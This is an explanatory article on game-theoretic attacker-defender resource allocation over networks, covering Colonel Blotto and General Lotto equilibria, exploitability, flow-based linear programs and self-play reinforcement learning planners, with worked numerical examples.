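# Attacker-defender resource allocation over networks: game-theoretic models and learned sequential planners

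## What are the attacker and the defender deciding?

In attacker-defender resource allocation, two opponents each decide how to commit limited resources across a network, and the best choice for either depends on what the other does. The resources might be sensors, guards, patrol boats or computing power, and the network might be a power grid, a computer system or a set of roads. Mathematicians have worked on versions of this problem since 1921, when Émile Borel published the first one. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to play one side or the other and to commit resources step by step.

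*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) opens with an operator who has fifteen intrusion sensors to protect a manufacturing network with twenty-five control loops (the feedback circuits that keep a temperature or a pressure where it should be). If each loop can take at most one sensor, there are 3,268,760 ways to place them. If several sensors can share a loop, there are about 25 billion. The operator can't rank these placements without some idea of where the attacker will strike, while the attacker is studying the same network for loops that the operator left poorly protected.

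Each loop in this example is a *node*, a place in the network that one side can attack and the other can defend. The fifteen sensors are the operator's *budget*. A complete decision about where everything goes is a *plan*, which game theorists call a pure strategy.

### One guard, two nodes

A much smaller game is enough to introduce the main ideas. A defender has one guard and two nodes, one worth 2 and the other worth 1. The attacker can hit one node. A guarded node survives, an unguarded one falls, and neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. The defender's losses are:

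| | Attacker hits the richer node | Attacker hits the poorer node |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards the richer node | 0 | 1 |
| Defender guards the poorer node | 2 | 0 |

Whatever the defender loses, the attacker gains, which makes this a *zero-sum game*.

A *best response* is the plan that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. If the defender guards the richer node, the attacker's best response is to hit the poorer one. But then the defender would rather guard the poorer node, the attacker would switch to the richer one, and the defender would move back, so no pair of plans is stable. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a network with one perfect sensor and two routes to two targets. That game isn't zero-sum and the attacker may use both routes at once, but wherever the defender places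 the sensor, at least one player would rather switch plans.

The defender can do better by randomising with a *mixed strategy*, a probability distribution over complete plans. Suppose the defender guards the richer node with probability p. The expected loss is then 2(1 − p) from an attack on the richer node and p from an attack on the poorer node. Raising p reduces the first loss and increases the second, so the defender minimises the worst-case expected loss by making them equal. Setting 2(1 − p) = p gives p = 2/3, and the expected loss is 2/3 whichever node the attacker hits.

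The attacker can do the same calculation. If the attacker hits the richer node with probability q, the expected loss is 1 − q when the guard is at the richer node and 2q when the guard is at the poorer one. These are equal at q = 1/3, where the loss is again 2/3. The attacker therefore hits the poorer node more often, because the guard is usually at the richer one.

The figure of 2/3 is the *value* of the game. The defender can guarantee an expected loss of at most 2/3, and the attacker can guarantee one of at least 2/3, whatever the other side does. The two mixed strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the two guaranteed amounts are equal in every finite zero-sum game. Such a game can have several equilibria, but Paarporn and Marden note that they all give the same payoff, so the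 defender needn't worry about which one the attacker chooses.

RAND's game theory primer *The Compleat Strategyst* (1954) has a version of this game with two nodes, worth 3 and 1. The defender favours the node worth 3 by odds of 3 to 1, and the attacker favours the node worth 1 by the same odds. *The Compleat Strategyst* also explains that the attacker can know the defender's odds and every past choice without harming the defender, as long as the next draw stays secret.

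Guarding nodes in proportion to their value is optimal with two nodes, but not in general. If one guard covers nodes worth 3, 2 and 1, the best strategy is to guard the first with probability 3/5, the second with probability 2/5 and the third never, for an expected loss of 6/5. The third node can be left unguarded because an attacker gains only 1 by choosing it. Guarding all three in proportion to their value would let the attacker raise the expected loss to 3/2.

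The usual measure of how bad a non-equilibrium strategy is is its *exploitability*, which *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) defines as what a best-responding adversary wins beyond the value of the game. A defender who always guards the richer node loses 1 to an attacker who knows this, so the exploitability is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Always guarding the poorer node loses 2, for an exploitability of 4/3. Choosing by a fair coin toss loses 1, because the attacker can hit the richer node every time, so it is as exploitable as always guarding the richer node. Randomising does better than that only if the defender guards the richer node more than half the time.

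Researchers don't all report exploitability in the same way. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) uses the average return of a best-responding opponent who plays half of the games on each side. A program that always guards the richer node when defending and always hits it when attacking has an exploitability of 1/2 by that convention, although its defence alone has an exploitability of 1/3.

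A defender with low exploitability can also do worse than another defender against a particular opponent. If an attacker always hits the richer node, the equilibrium defender still loses 2/3 per game on average. A defender who always guards that node loses nothing, but could lose 1 if the attacker switched to the other node. Li and Huang start from this trade-off between guaranteeing the value of the game and exploiting a flawed opponent. A planner can therefore score well against a weak opponent and still have a bad worst case, so comparisons between planners depend heavily on the choice of test opponent.

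### How the models differ

Even with two nodes, the defender's loss depends on who moves first and what the other side sees. If the attacker sees which node is guarded, the defender's best option is to guard the richer node and lose 1. If the attacker knows only the probability that each node is guarded, the expected loss is again 2/3, the same as when both sides move at once. Lin and colleagues study these three information rules on a single network, with sensors on its edges and an attacker who picks routes. They find that in the zero-sum case, revealing only the probabilities gives the same payoffs as simultaneous play. When the two sides value the targets differently, the payoffs under these two rules can differ. In much of the work on interdiction, which means spending a budget to delay or remove parts of a network that an opponent wants to use, one side commits first and the other responds.

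Nodes may be separate or connected. In a Colonel Blotto game, the classic model of spreading a budget over several contests, each node is a separate contest and a player's payoff is the total value of the nodes won. When nodes are connected, an intruder may have to travel along edges to reach a target, or a defender may only be able to shift resources between neighbouring nodes. The outcome may also depend on all the nodes together, as when an attacker can compromise a whole computer network through a single weak point, so the defender has to hold every node.

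A side may also commit its budget all at once or in stages. Paarporn and Marden describe a two-stage game in which one player publicly places some resources before the main contest. Unit for unit, these early resources are less effective than those held back, because the opponent can see them and plan around them.

Each side's decision also depends on what it knows. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term *perfect information* for games such as Go, where players take turns and everyone can see the position and the full history. Texas hold'em is a game of imperfect information because players hold private cards. The two-node game is also one by this definition, because both sides choose at the same moment. Real attackers and defenders often don't know the other side's budget or how much the other side values each node, either.

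### Learning to commit resources

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program learns from experience to make a series of decisions. At each step the program, or *agent*, receives a *state*, a description of the current situation. Its *policy* is the rule that turns the state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The action changes the state and may bring a *reward*, a number that scores the result. The aim is to choose the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The program plays many games, and training shifts the policy toward actions that tended to lead to high totals, so nobody has to label the right action. A *learned planner* is a policy trained this way, usually a neural network, that uses the current state to choose the next commitment of resources.

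*Reinforcement Learning for Game-Theoretic Resource Allocation on Graphs* (An and Zhou, 2025) models two players with units spread over a graph. At each step, both players move units along its edges simultaneously. The state gives the first player's units minus the second player's at each node. An action tells every unit to stay put or move to a particular neighbouring node. The reward is 1 if the player now holds more nodes than the opponent, −1 if fewer, and 0 if they hold the same number. With five nodes and eight units, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 possible actions before excluding moves between nodes with no edge between them.

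An and Zhou train their planners with two standard algorithms. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) estimates the total reward after each action, and the trained policy normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the action probabilities directly and limits the size of each update. The difference matters when a player needs to randomize, because always taking the action with the highest estimate is a pure strategy. Every pure strategy for the two-node defender has an exploitability of at least 1/3.

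The agent also needs an opponent. In *self-play*, the opponent is a copy of the agent or one of its past versions. This requires no human examples, and the opponent improves as the agent does. But if each side in the two-node game keeps learning the best response to the other's latest plan, both will keep switching between the nodes forever. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this well-known fault as overfitting to a single opponent and forgetting how to beat past ones.

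One common fix is to keep training against older versions of the opponent. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against earlier ones. Another fix is *fictitious play*, in which each side learns the best response to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. In the two-node game, those averages converge to the equilibrium odds. There is no such general guarantee for large games played by neural networks, and Zhang and colleagues list convergence to suboptimal strategies among the limitations of self-play.

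### One step at a time

Committing resources one at a time differs from choosing a whole plan at once, and how much depends on whether the opponent acts between steps.

If the operator places all fifteen sensors before the attack begins, the opponent does nothing during placement, and choosing their locations one at a time is just a way to build a plan. The planner then compares at most 25 loops at each of fifteen steps, instead of 3,268,760 plans at once. This doesn't rule out any strategies, because a policy that randomises at each step can reproduce any mixed strategy over whole plans, as long as the state records the sensors already placed.

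The value of one sensor can depend on the sensors placed after it. If a target has two separate routes leading to it and the attacker can see the sensors, one perfect sensor achieves nothing because the attacker uses the other route, but two sensors, one on each route, stop the attack. A *heuristic* (a fixed rule of thumb) that always takes the largest immediate gain would place the first sensor elsewhere if that offered even a small gain. Reinforcement learning can in principle learn to place the pair, since it scores an action by all the reward that follows, but it first has to find the pair by chance during training.

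If the opponent acts between steps, a fixed plan may no longer be good enough. The defender can hold back part of the budget, see where the first attack lands and respond, so the defender has to choose a rule for what to do in every situation that might come up. Such a rule can beat every fixed plan. In the two-node example, the expected loss drops from 2/3 to zero if the defender can see which node will be attacked before placing the guard.

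Early moves also restrict later ones. An and Zhou point out that on a graph where units move only between neighbours, a player may need several steps to reach a desired allocation, or may be unable to reach it. The opponent also adapts in the meantime. In their five-node example, the game is level and the red player can win by moving one unit from node 1 to node 5. The blue player knows this and moves one unit from node 5 to node 1 at the same time. The game is level again, but the units are in new places and each player has a new set of possible moves.

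## How should limited resources be spread over separate nodes?

The oldest model of this problem is the Colonel Blotto game, in which both sides commit their whole budgets simultaneously and cannot reallocate them afterwards.

### Why a fixed plan fails

The weaker side has a budget of X units, and the stronger side has a larger budget of Y. There are n nodes, and node j is worth v_j to both sides. The weaker side chooses nonnegative amounts x_1, …, x_n that add up to at most X, and the stronger side chooses y_1, …, y_n in the same way from Y. Whoever has more units at a node takes its whole value, and a side's payoff is the total value of the nodes it wins. Leftover units are worth nothing, so both sides may as well spend everything.

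Models differ in how they treat ties. *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950) gives a tied node to nobody. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) splits its value equally, and Paarporn and Marden award it to one player named in advance. According to *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015), if the units are finely divisible, the tie rule matters only when one side is much weaker than the other.

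Suppose the weaker side has 60 units, the stronger side has 100, and there are ten nodes worth 1 each. However the stronger side splits its units, the five most lightly held nodes have at most 50 units between them. If the weaker side knows the split, it can use its 60 units to exceed the stronger side's allocation at all five and win them. If the stronger side knows the weaker side's split, it can match that split, add four units at each node and win all ten. With the right mixed strategies, the stronger side wins seven nodes on average and the weaker side wins three.

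One exception is when the stronger side has more than n times the weaker side's budget. It can then put more than the weaker side's whole budget on every node and win them all. Gross and Wagner found another exception with three nodes and equal budgets. If one node is worth at least as much as the other two together, both sides should put their whole budget on it.

### Early solutions

Borel's 1921 paper considered both divisible resources and resources that come in whole units, as *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) notes. Accounts differ on who first solved the game. Paarporn and Marden credit Borel's 1921 paper with the solution for equal budgets and three equal nodes, while Kovenock and Roberson, and Dziubiński in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025), credit a 1938 book by Borel and Jean Ville.

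In a RAND memorandum for the US Air Force, Gross and Wagner described Colonel Blotto and an enemy fighting over a set of hills, and solved the two-hill game for any budgets. With 60 units against 100 again, but only two equal nodes, the stronger side can toss a coin between placing 30 and 70 units and placing 70 and 30. The weaker side can't beat 70 at either node or put more than 30 on both, so it expects to win at most half a node. It can guarantee that half by putting all 60 units on a node chosen at random, since the stronger side can't match 60 at both. Each side can therefore play optimally by randomizing between two allocations, even though it has infinitely many to choose from.

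For three nodes and equal budgets, Gross and Wagner draw a triangle whose sides are proportional to the nodes' values. They inscribe a circle in it, put a hemisphere over the circle, choose a random point on the hemisphere's surface and drop it straight down onto the triangle. Lines from that point to the corners divide the triangle into three smaller ones, each with one of the original sides as its base. Each node gets a share of the budget equal to the share of the area in the small triangle whose base represents that node.

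The three areas always fill the whole triangle, so the plan uses exactly the budget. Parallel slices of a sphere with equal thickness have equal surface area, whatever direction they are cut in. The distance from the dropped point to any side is therefore uniform between zero and the circle's diameter, and so the amount at each node is uniform between zero and twice its average. With 60 units and three equal nodes, each node is equally likely to get any amount from 0 to 40 units, and the total is always 60.

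The same construction works for any number of equal nodes if the budgets are equal, with a regular polygon in place of the triangle. Gross and Wagner also found very different solutions for three equal nodes, including a "snowflake" of tiny hexagons that can cover an arbitrarily small part of the space of plans. In every solution they found, the amount at each node was uniformly distributed. They suspected that this was true of all solutions but couldn't prove it, and Bichler and Ghosh credit the proof to Brian Roberson's 2006 paper. In it, Roberson also solved the game for unequal budgets on three or more equal nodes, a problem that had been open for more than fifty years.

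### Dropping the fixed total

Unequal budgets are difficult to handle because a side's expected payoff depends only on the distribution of its amounts at each node taken separately (the *marginal distributions*), while its budget limits the sum of the amounts in every draw from a mixed strategy. Correlation between nodes, such as a large amount at one tending to come with a small amount at another, doesn't directly affect the payoff, but a strategy without the right correlation may exceed the budget. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2010) therefore describes this correlation as purely a constraint.

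The *General Lotto game* removes this constraint by requiring each side to keep to its budget only on average. A side with 100 units may spend 130 in one play and 70 in another. Roger Myerson used the divisible version to study elections in 1993, and Hart (2008) named the game in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*.

Let V be the total value of the nodes, and suppose the stronger side draws its amount at node j uniformly between 0 and 2v_jY/V. The average amount at node j is v_jY/V, and these averages add up to Y, so the strategy stays within its average budget. If the weaker side puts x units on node j, it wins with probability at most x ÷ (2v_jY/V). Multiplying by the node's value v_j gives an expected gain of at most xV/(2Y), which is the same for every node. With X units on average, the weaker side therefore can't expect to gain more than VX/(2Y) in total.

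The weaker side can also guarantee this amount. At each node, it places nothing with probability 1 − X/Y, and otherwise draws from the same uniform distribution as the stronger side. Its average spending is X/Y times the stronger side's, which is exactly X. If the stronger side puts y units on node j, its expected gain there is at most

v_j(1 − X/Y) + (X/Y) × yV/(2Y).

Summing this over all nodes, with an average total of Y, gives the stronger side at most V(1 − X/(2Y)), which leaves the weaker side at least VX/(2Y). The two sides' guarantees add up to V, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium in which the weaker side expects the fraction X/(2Y) of the total value.

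When two sides spread 100 and 60 units over ten equal nodes, the stronger side draws its allocation to each node uniformly between 0 and 20 units. The weaker side abandons each node with probability 0.4 and otherwise draws from the same range, so it averages 0.6 × 10 = 6 units per node, or 60 in total. It contests six nodes on average and wins half of those, for an expected three nodes, or 60/200 of the ten.

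Abandoning four nodes in ten lets the weaker side make larger bids at the others, so the stronger side needs more units to guarantee a win at any one node. If the weaker side instead contested every node, drawing each bid uniformly between 0 and 12 to keep the same average, the stronger side could guarantee a win at a node by placing 12 units there. Its 100 units would then secure more than eight nodes.

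*The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (2020) gives an intuitive explanation for the uniform distribution. If some amounts offered a better chance of winning per unit than others, the opponent would shift its bids toward them. In equilibrium, every amount the opponent uses must therefore offer the same return on each additional unit. In the ten-node example, another unit is worth 0.05 nodes to the weaker side and 0.03 nodes to the stronger side, wherever they put it. Kovenock and Roberson treat these figures as prices. Each side acts as though it were bidding in a separate auction at every node and paying for its units whether it wins or loses.

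Paarporn and Marden point out that the payoff depends only on the total value of the nodes and the ratio of the two budgets. Splitting one node into five smaller ones or doubling both budgets therefore doesn't change the payoff.

All of this assumes that each node is worth the same to both sides. If it isn't, the game may have several equilibria with different payoffs. Kovenock and Roberson give an example in which the sides have equal budgets but agree only on the worth of nodes that make up a tenth of the total value. Each side values half of the remaining nodes nine times as highly as the other side does. The game has five equilibria. In one, each side gets 82% of what it could win, and in another, one side gets 93% and the other 54%. A defender who knows the equilibrium strategies therefore still can't predict the result without knowing which equilibrium the attacker is playing.

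### Getting the total right every time

In Colonel Blotto, the stronger side can't make ten independent draws between 0 and 20, because their total would average 100 but exceed the budget of 100 half the time. Scaling the amounts down afterwards would change the distribution at each node, and the argument for the equilibrium would no longer apply. Because the total must average 100 and never exceed it, the ten amounts must add up to exactly 100 every time.

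With ten equal nodes, both sides can adapt their Lotto strategies to Blotto, where each side's total must be exact. The stronger side groups the nodes into five pairs. For each pair it draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 20, then places u units on one node and 20 − u on the other. Each node's amount is still uniform, and the total is always 5 × 20 = 100. The weaker side chooses six nodes at random, groups them into three pairs and does the same, for a total of exactly 60. Each strategy still limits every possible response as it did in Lotto, so the two strategies form an equilibrium of Blotto. The weaker side still expects to win three nodes.

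Such pairs aren't available when the nodes have different values or the number of contested nodes is odd. The weaker side also can't place more than X units on one node, but its largest Lotto draw at node j is 2v_jY/V. So if any node is worth more than the fraction X/(2Y) of the total value, the Lotto strategy is impossible in Blotto. *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (2019) also gives this reason why the Lotto distributions can fail, and adds that the draws may together exceed the budget even when each one fits within it.

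When both sides agree on each node's value, this second problem can be solved. Bichler and Ghosh report that the Lotto payoff carries over to Blotto with these distributions exactly when no node is worth more than X/(2Y) of the total. With 60 units against 100, the limit is 30%. For n nodes of equal value, the condition becomes X/Y ≥ 2/n.

*An algorithmic solution to the Blotto game using multi-marginal couplings* (2022) builds Blotto strategies out of Lotto solutions in this way, and Bichler and Ghosh give a faster method that is also exact. Their program first chooses at random which nodes to abandon, adjusting two nodes at a time so that the expected total stays on budget. Once at most one node is undecided, it merges the others into at most three groups and treats each group as a single large node. This leaves at most four amounts, which the program coordinates using explicit formulas.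 It then divides each group's amount among its nodes in fixed proportions, which keeps every node's distribution uniform. The time per draw grows linearly with the number of nodes.

Below the threshold, the weaker side does worse in Blotto than in Lotto. Suppose it has 15 units against 100 on ten equal nodes. Its Lotto strategy would sometimes place as many as 20 units on a node, which is more than its whole budget. Roberson's *Errata* (2010) gives the solution for budget ratios from 1/(n − 1) to 2/n. In this example, the weaker side abandons each node with probability 0.8 and otherwise draws uniformly between 0 and 15. The stronger side places exactly 15 units on each node with probability 1/3 and otherwise draws uniformly below 15. Placing 15 makes the node safe because it matches the weaker side's entire budget and ties at this level go to the stronger side. The weaker side expects to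 win a fraction 2/n − 2Y/(n²X) of the total, which is 0.67 nodes here, compared with 0.75 in Lotto.

As the ratio falls from 1/(n − 1) to 1/n, the payoff drops to zero in infinitely many steps. If the nodes also have unequal values, no general formula exists for this range. Bichler and Ghosh gave the first efficient algorithm that approximates an equilibrium as closely as desired for any budgets and any node values shared by both sides.

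Paarporn and Marden call Lotto an accurate approximation of Blotto with about ten nodes or more. This is fair if one measures the error against the total value, but the approximation can mislead a very weak side. With 10 units against 100 on ten nodes, that side wins half a node on average in Lotto but nothing in Blotto.

### Guards that can't be divided

Many practical problems need whole units, because resources such as guards can't be divided. Hart approached these problems in two steps, which Dziubiński explains in detail. If the nodes are equal, a player can split its budget into n piles and assign them to the n nodes at random. The opponent can't tell one node from another, so only the sizes of the piles matter. These sizes form a probability distribution whose mean is the budget divided by n. The first step is therefore to solve the Lotto game for whole numbers, and the second is to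 look for piles that reproduce its optimal distribution. If such piles exist for both sides, they also solve the Blotto game.

In the ten-node example, the stronger side divides its 100 units into piles of 1, 3, 5, and so on up to 19, and assigns them to the nodes at random. The weaker side randomly picks three of the five pairs 1 and 19, 3 and 17, 5 and 15, 7 and 13, and 9 and 11, which uses 60 units. It then assigns those six piles to random nodes and leaves the other four nodes empty. If a tie counts as half a win, the weaker side again expects to win three nodes, and neither side can do better by changing its strategy.

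Hart solved all whole-unit games with equal budgets and equal nodes, and some in which the budgets are close. Dziubiński extended the solutions to most unequal budgets. Some cases still have no general formula, such as when the stronger side has 100 units to spread over ten nodes and the weaker side has between 11 and 17, although algorithms can compute the answer for any particular game.

A whole-unit solution is safe only against an opponent who must also use whole units. If the weaker side could divide its units, it could put slightly more than 5 on six nodes and slightly more than 7 on the other four. This uses just over 58 units and wins an expected 3.4 nodes against the shuffled odd numbers, instead of three. Using smaller units doesn't necessarily fix this. Bichler and Ghosh construct a two-node game in which one player can gain a twelfth of the total value by using amounts between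 the permitted ones, however small the units are.

### When more units only improve the odds

Winner-takes-all is a strong assumption, because eleven guards can lose to ten attackers who have better equipment or a better position. Paarporn and Marden describe a rule with a head start, in which a player wins node j if x_j + p_j ≥ y_j. A positive p_j is an advantage at that node, such as an existing wall, and a negative p_j is a handicap. The Lotto version has a closed-form payoff when one player has all the advantages. When each player has some, an algorithm can approximate the equilibrium.

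The *lottery rule* changes the game much more. A side that places x_j units on node j against an opponent's y_j wins the node with probability x_j/(x_j + y_j), as if each unit were a ticket in a draw. Kovenock and Roberson credit Lawrence Friedman with introducing this version of Blotto in 1958.

Here both sides should spread their budgets in proportion to the values of the nodes, without randomising. If the weaker side spends slightly more at node j, it gains at the rate v_jy_j/(x_j + y_j)². When both sides spend in proportion to value, this rate equals VY/(X + Y)² at every node, so the weaker side gains nothing by moving a small amount from one node to another. Larger moves don't help either, because each additional unit at a node adds less than the one before. The same reasoning applies to the stronger side. The weaker side expects to get the fraction X/(X + Y) of the total value, and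 neither side loses anything by letting the other see its plan first.

In the ten-node example, the weaker side puts 6 units on each node and the stronger side puts 10, so the weaker side wins each node with probability 6/16, or 3.75 nodes on average. The lottery rule is better for the weaker side whenever the budgets differ, because X + Y is then less than 2Y. The table shows how many of the ten equal nodes the weaker side can expect to win against 100 units, assuming units are divisible.

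| Weaker side's budget | General Lotto | Colonel Blotto | Blotto with the lottery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.91 |

A strategy designed for one rule can do badly under the other. If the weaker side abandons nodes with probability 0.4 and draws between 0 and 20 units at the others, it wins only about 2.7 nodes under the lottery rule against an opponent with 10 units everywhere. Placing 6 units at every node under winner-takes-all is worse, because it wins nothing against the same opponent.

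The winning rule therefore also affects which learned planners can be optimal. A neural network that always produces the same allocation could play optimally under the lottery rule, but an opponent could usually exploit it under winner-takes-all, the rule in An and Zhou's graph game.

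## How is an equilibrium found when there are too many allocations to list?

A player can divide B whole units among k nodes in C(B + k − 1, k − 1) ways, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. This comes to 1,001 allocations for 10 units on 5 nodes and about 4.3 trillion for 100 units on 10 nodes.

The standard way to solve a zero-sum game is with a *linear program*, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. One side's program has a variable for the probability of each of its plans and a constraint for each of the opponent's plans. Each constraint requires the side's expected payoff against that plan to be at least u, and a solver makes u as large as possible. This works well for 10 units on 5 nodes, but for 100 units against 60 on 10 nodes, the stronger side's program would have 4.3 trillion variables and 57 billion constraints. The formulas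 of Hart and Dziubiński avoid this problem when all nodes are equal, but in most networks some nodes matter more than others.

### Allocations as paths

Expected payoffs in Blotto depend only on the marginal distributions, which give the probability of each amount at each node. A strategy for 100 units on ten nodes can therefore be described with 10 × 101 = 1,010 probabilities instead of 4.3 trillion. *From Duels to Battlefields* (Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) uses this shorter description to present the first polynomial-time algorithm for the whole-unit game, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the numbers of units and nodes. The algorithm works for any budgets and any zero-sum payoff rule at each node.

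Many lists of probabilities don't correspond to any mixed strategy. Suppose a player with two units and two nodes places 0 or 2 units on the first node with equal probability and always places 1 on the second. The total averages the required 2, but it is always 1 or 3. Ruling out every such list takes exponentially many constraints. Ahmadinejad and colleagues therefore used the ellipsoid method, which doesn't need a full list of constraints as long as a subroutine can find one that the current solution violates. This made the problem solvable in theory. However, *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game* (Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) gives the method's complexity as O(N¹²K⁴) for N units and K nodes, which means that doubling the number of units multiplies the work by 4,096, and calls the method practically impossible to run.

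Behnezhad and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary linear program based on a *layered graph*. A player visits the nodes in a fixed order and places some units at each. Later choices are limited only by how many units the player has already placed, so the graph has one layer of points for each stage, with a point for every possible running total. An arrow from "3 units placed after four nodes" to "8 units placed after five nodes" means placing 5 units on the fifth node. Allocations correspond one-to-one with paths from the start, where the player has placed nothing, to the end, where the player has placed everything. For 100 units on ten nodes, all 4.3 trillion paths use the same 41,410 arrows.

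A mixed strategy becomes a *flow* through this graph. One unit of flow leaves the start, and each path carries an amount equal to its probability. In a valid flow, no arrow carries a negative amount, and whatever enters an intermediate point also leaves it. Any valid flow corresponds to at least one mixed strategy. To recover one, a program picks a path that carries flow and finds the smallest flow on any of its arrows. It uses that amount as the probability of the path's allocation, subtracts it from every arrow on the path, and repeats until no flow is left. Each subtraction empties at least one arrow, so the final strategy never mixes more than 41,410 allocations.

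Different mixed strategies can produce the same flow. With two units and four nodes, a player might choose with equal probability between (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), or between (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). In both cases the player has always allocated one unit after the first two nodes, and the flows are identical. Either strategy can be used, because both have the same expected payoff against every opponent.

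The graph also makes it easy to find a best response. Behnezhad and colleagues illustrate their flows with a player who has three units and three nodes and plays (0, 2, 1) with probability 0.3, (2, 0, 1) with probability 0.4 and (3, 0, 0) with probability 0.3. Suppose that each node is worth 1, ties split the value, and the opponent also has three units. The opponent's expected gain from each amount at each node is:

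| Units placed | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The opponent first works out the most it can gain from nodes 1 and 2 together, which is 0.50 with no units, 0.85 with one, 1.00 with two and 1.20 with three. It then adds the gain from placing the remaining units on node 3, for totals of 1.50, 1.85, 1.65 and 1.35. The best response is therefore (0, 1, 2), which wins 1.85 nodes on average. The budgets are equal, so the value of the game is 1.5 nodes and the original strategy has an exploitability of 0.35. This technique, *dynamic programming*, keeps only the best result for each running total of units instead of comparing whole allocations. It is equivalent to finding the most valuable path through the opponent's layered graph.

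The linear program combines the two graphs. Its first set of constraints describes a valid flow for one player. The second set assigns a number to each point in the opponent's graph. For every arrow into a point, that point's number must be at least the number at the arrow's start plus the gain along the arrow. The number at the end of the graph is at least the payoff of the opponent's best response, and the solver finds the flow that minimizes this number. The program has on the order of N²K variables and constraints, and Behnezhad and colleagues prove that any linear program describing the optimal strategies needs at least a constant fraction of that many constraints.

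The method also handles several kinds of resources, such as guards and sensors, but the program grows quickly with the number of kinds. With c kinds, N² becomes N²ᶜ, so adding a second kind with 100 units multiplies the program's size by about 10,000.

### Learning an equilibrium by self-play

Another approach is to have two learning algorithms play each other many times. Each is designed to keep its *regret* low, meaning the gap between its payoff and what the best fixed plan in hindsight would have given. A common method, regret matching, plays each action with probability proportional to how much higher the algorithm's payoff would have been if it had always chosen that action. If no action would have done better, the algorithm can choose any of them.

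In a zero-sum game, if both sides have low average regret, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium. The defender's best fixed plan in hindsight is also a best response to the attacker's average strategy. Its payoff against that average equals the defender's average earnings per round plus the defender's average regret. The same is true for the attacker. The two sides' earnings cancel out, so the exploitabilities of the two average strategies add up to the sum of the two average regrets. With standard methods, total regret grows at most as the square root of the number of rounds, so playing four times as many rounds halves the bound on the error. This guarantee covers only the average strategies, and the strategies played in each round may still be cycling when play stops.

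Bichler and Ghosh use a related learning rule, multiplicative weights, in their approximation algorithm for divisible units. Dynamic programming picks the allocations, so the algorithm never lists the candidates. They also report that the learning methods of Beaglehole and colleagues (2023) find approximate equilibria of the whole-unit game in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the budgets. The layered graph scales less well because it has a separate point for every possible running total.

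*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2026) compares self-play with linear programming in a game with two stages. Both sides first allocate their units, then play a separate zero-sum game at each node without seeing how many units the other side sent there. The payoffs at each node depend on the units both sides placed there. For example, a defender might divide patrols among several ports and then choose a patrol route within each one.

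To represent this, Afiouni and colleagues add variables to the flow that give the probability of placing a given number of units on a node and then taking a given action there. If a player's total payoff is the sum over all nodes, an equilibrium always exists and a linear program can find it in polynomial time. In their experiments, each node used the lottery rule, and both players could also double the stakes there. The linear program was fast on small games but much slower on larger ones, where a commercial solver sometimes ran out of memory or failed for numerical reasons. Self-play scaled better, but its answers were approximate because Afiouni and colleagues stopped it once the gap between the two sides' guarantees fell below 0.002.

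The results change if the payoff is that of the worst node instead of the sum over nodes, as in a computer network where one breach is enough. When both sides allocate whole units, there may then be no equilibrium. Each side still has a strategy with the best guarantee, but the two guarantees may not be equal. If only the defender allocates units, an equilibrium exists and is easy to compute. Taking the minimum over nodes is then like letting the attacker pick a node to attack before picking an action to use there.

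An equilibrium is harder to find when units are divisible. Afiouni and colleagues looked for equilibria in which the allocation is fixed and only the actions at the nodes are random, since a security service may not be able to move its resources every day. When both sides allocate, such an equilibrium may not exist under either way of combining the nodes. When only the defender allocates and the overall payoff is that of the worst node, one exists if the payoffs change continuously with the number of units.

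### When the two sides want different things

Most of these guarantees require one side's gain to be the other side's loss. But an attacker and a defender may value the same node differently, which makes the game *general-sum*. Ahmadinejad and colleagues noted that a general-sum Blotto game with just two nodes can represent any two-player game. A player with m − 1 units and two nodes has exactly m allocations, so choosing one is the same as choosing among m unrelated options. The payoffs in such a game can be bizarre, with a player losing a node by sending too many guards to it, so the result might not hold if payoffs like these were ruled out.

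*The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, 2026) shows that finding even an approximate equilibrium is *PPAD-hard* with two nodes, if the required accuracy tightens as the game grows. This holds even when adding units at a node never hurts the player who adds them and never helps the opponent. It also holds when, for any given number of enemy units, the payoff changes at no more than three thresholds. PPAD-hardness means that a fast algorithm for these games would give a fast algorithm for approximate equilibria in all two-player games, which nobody has found.

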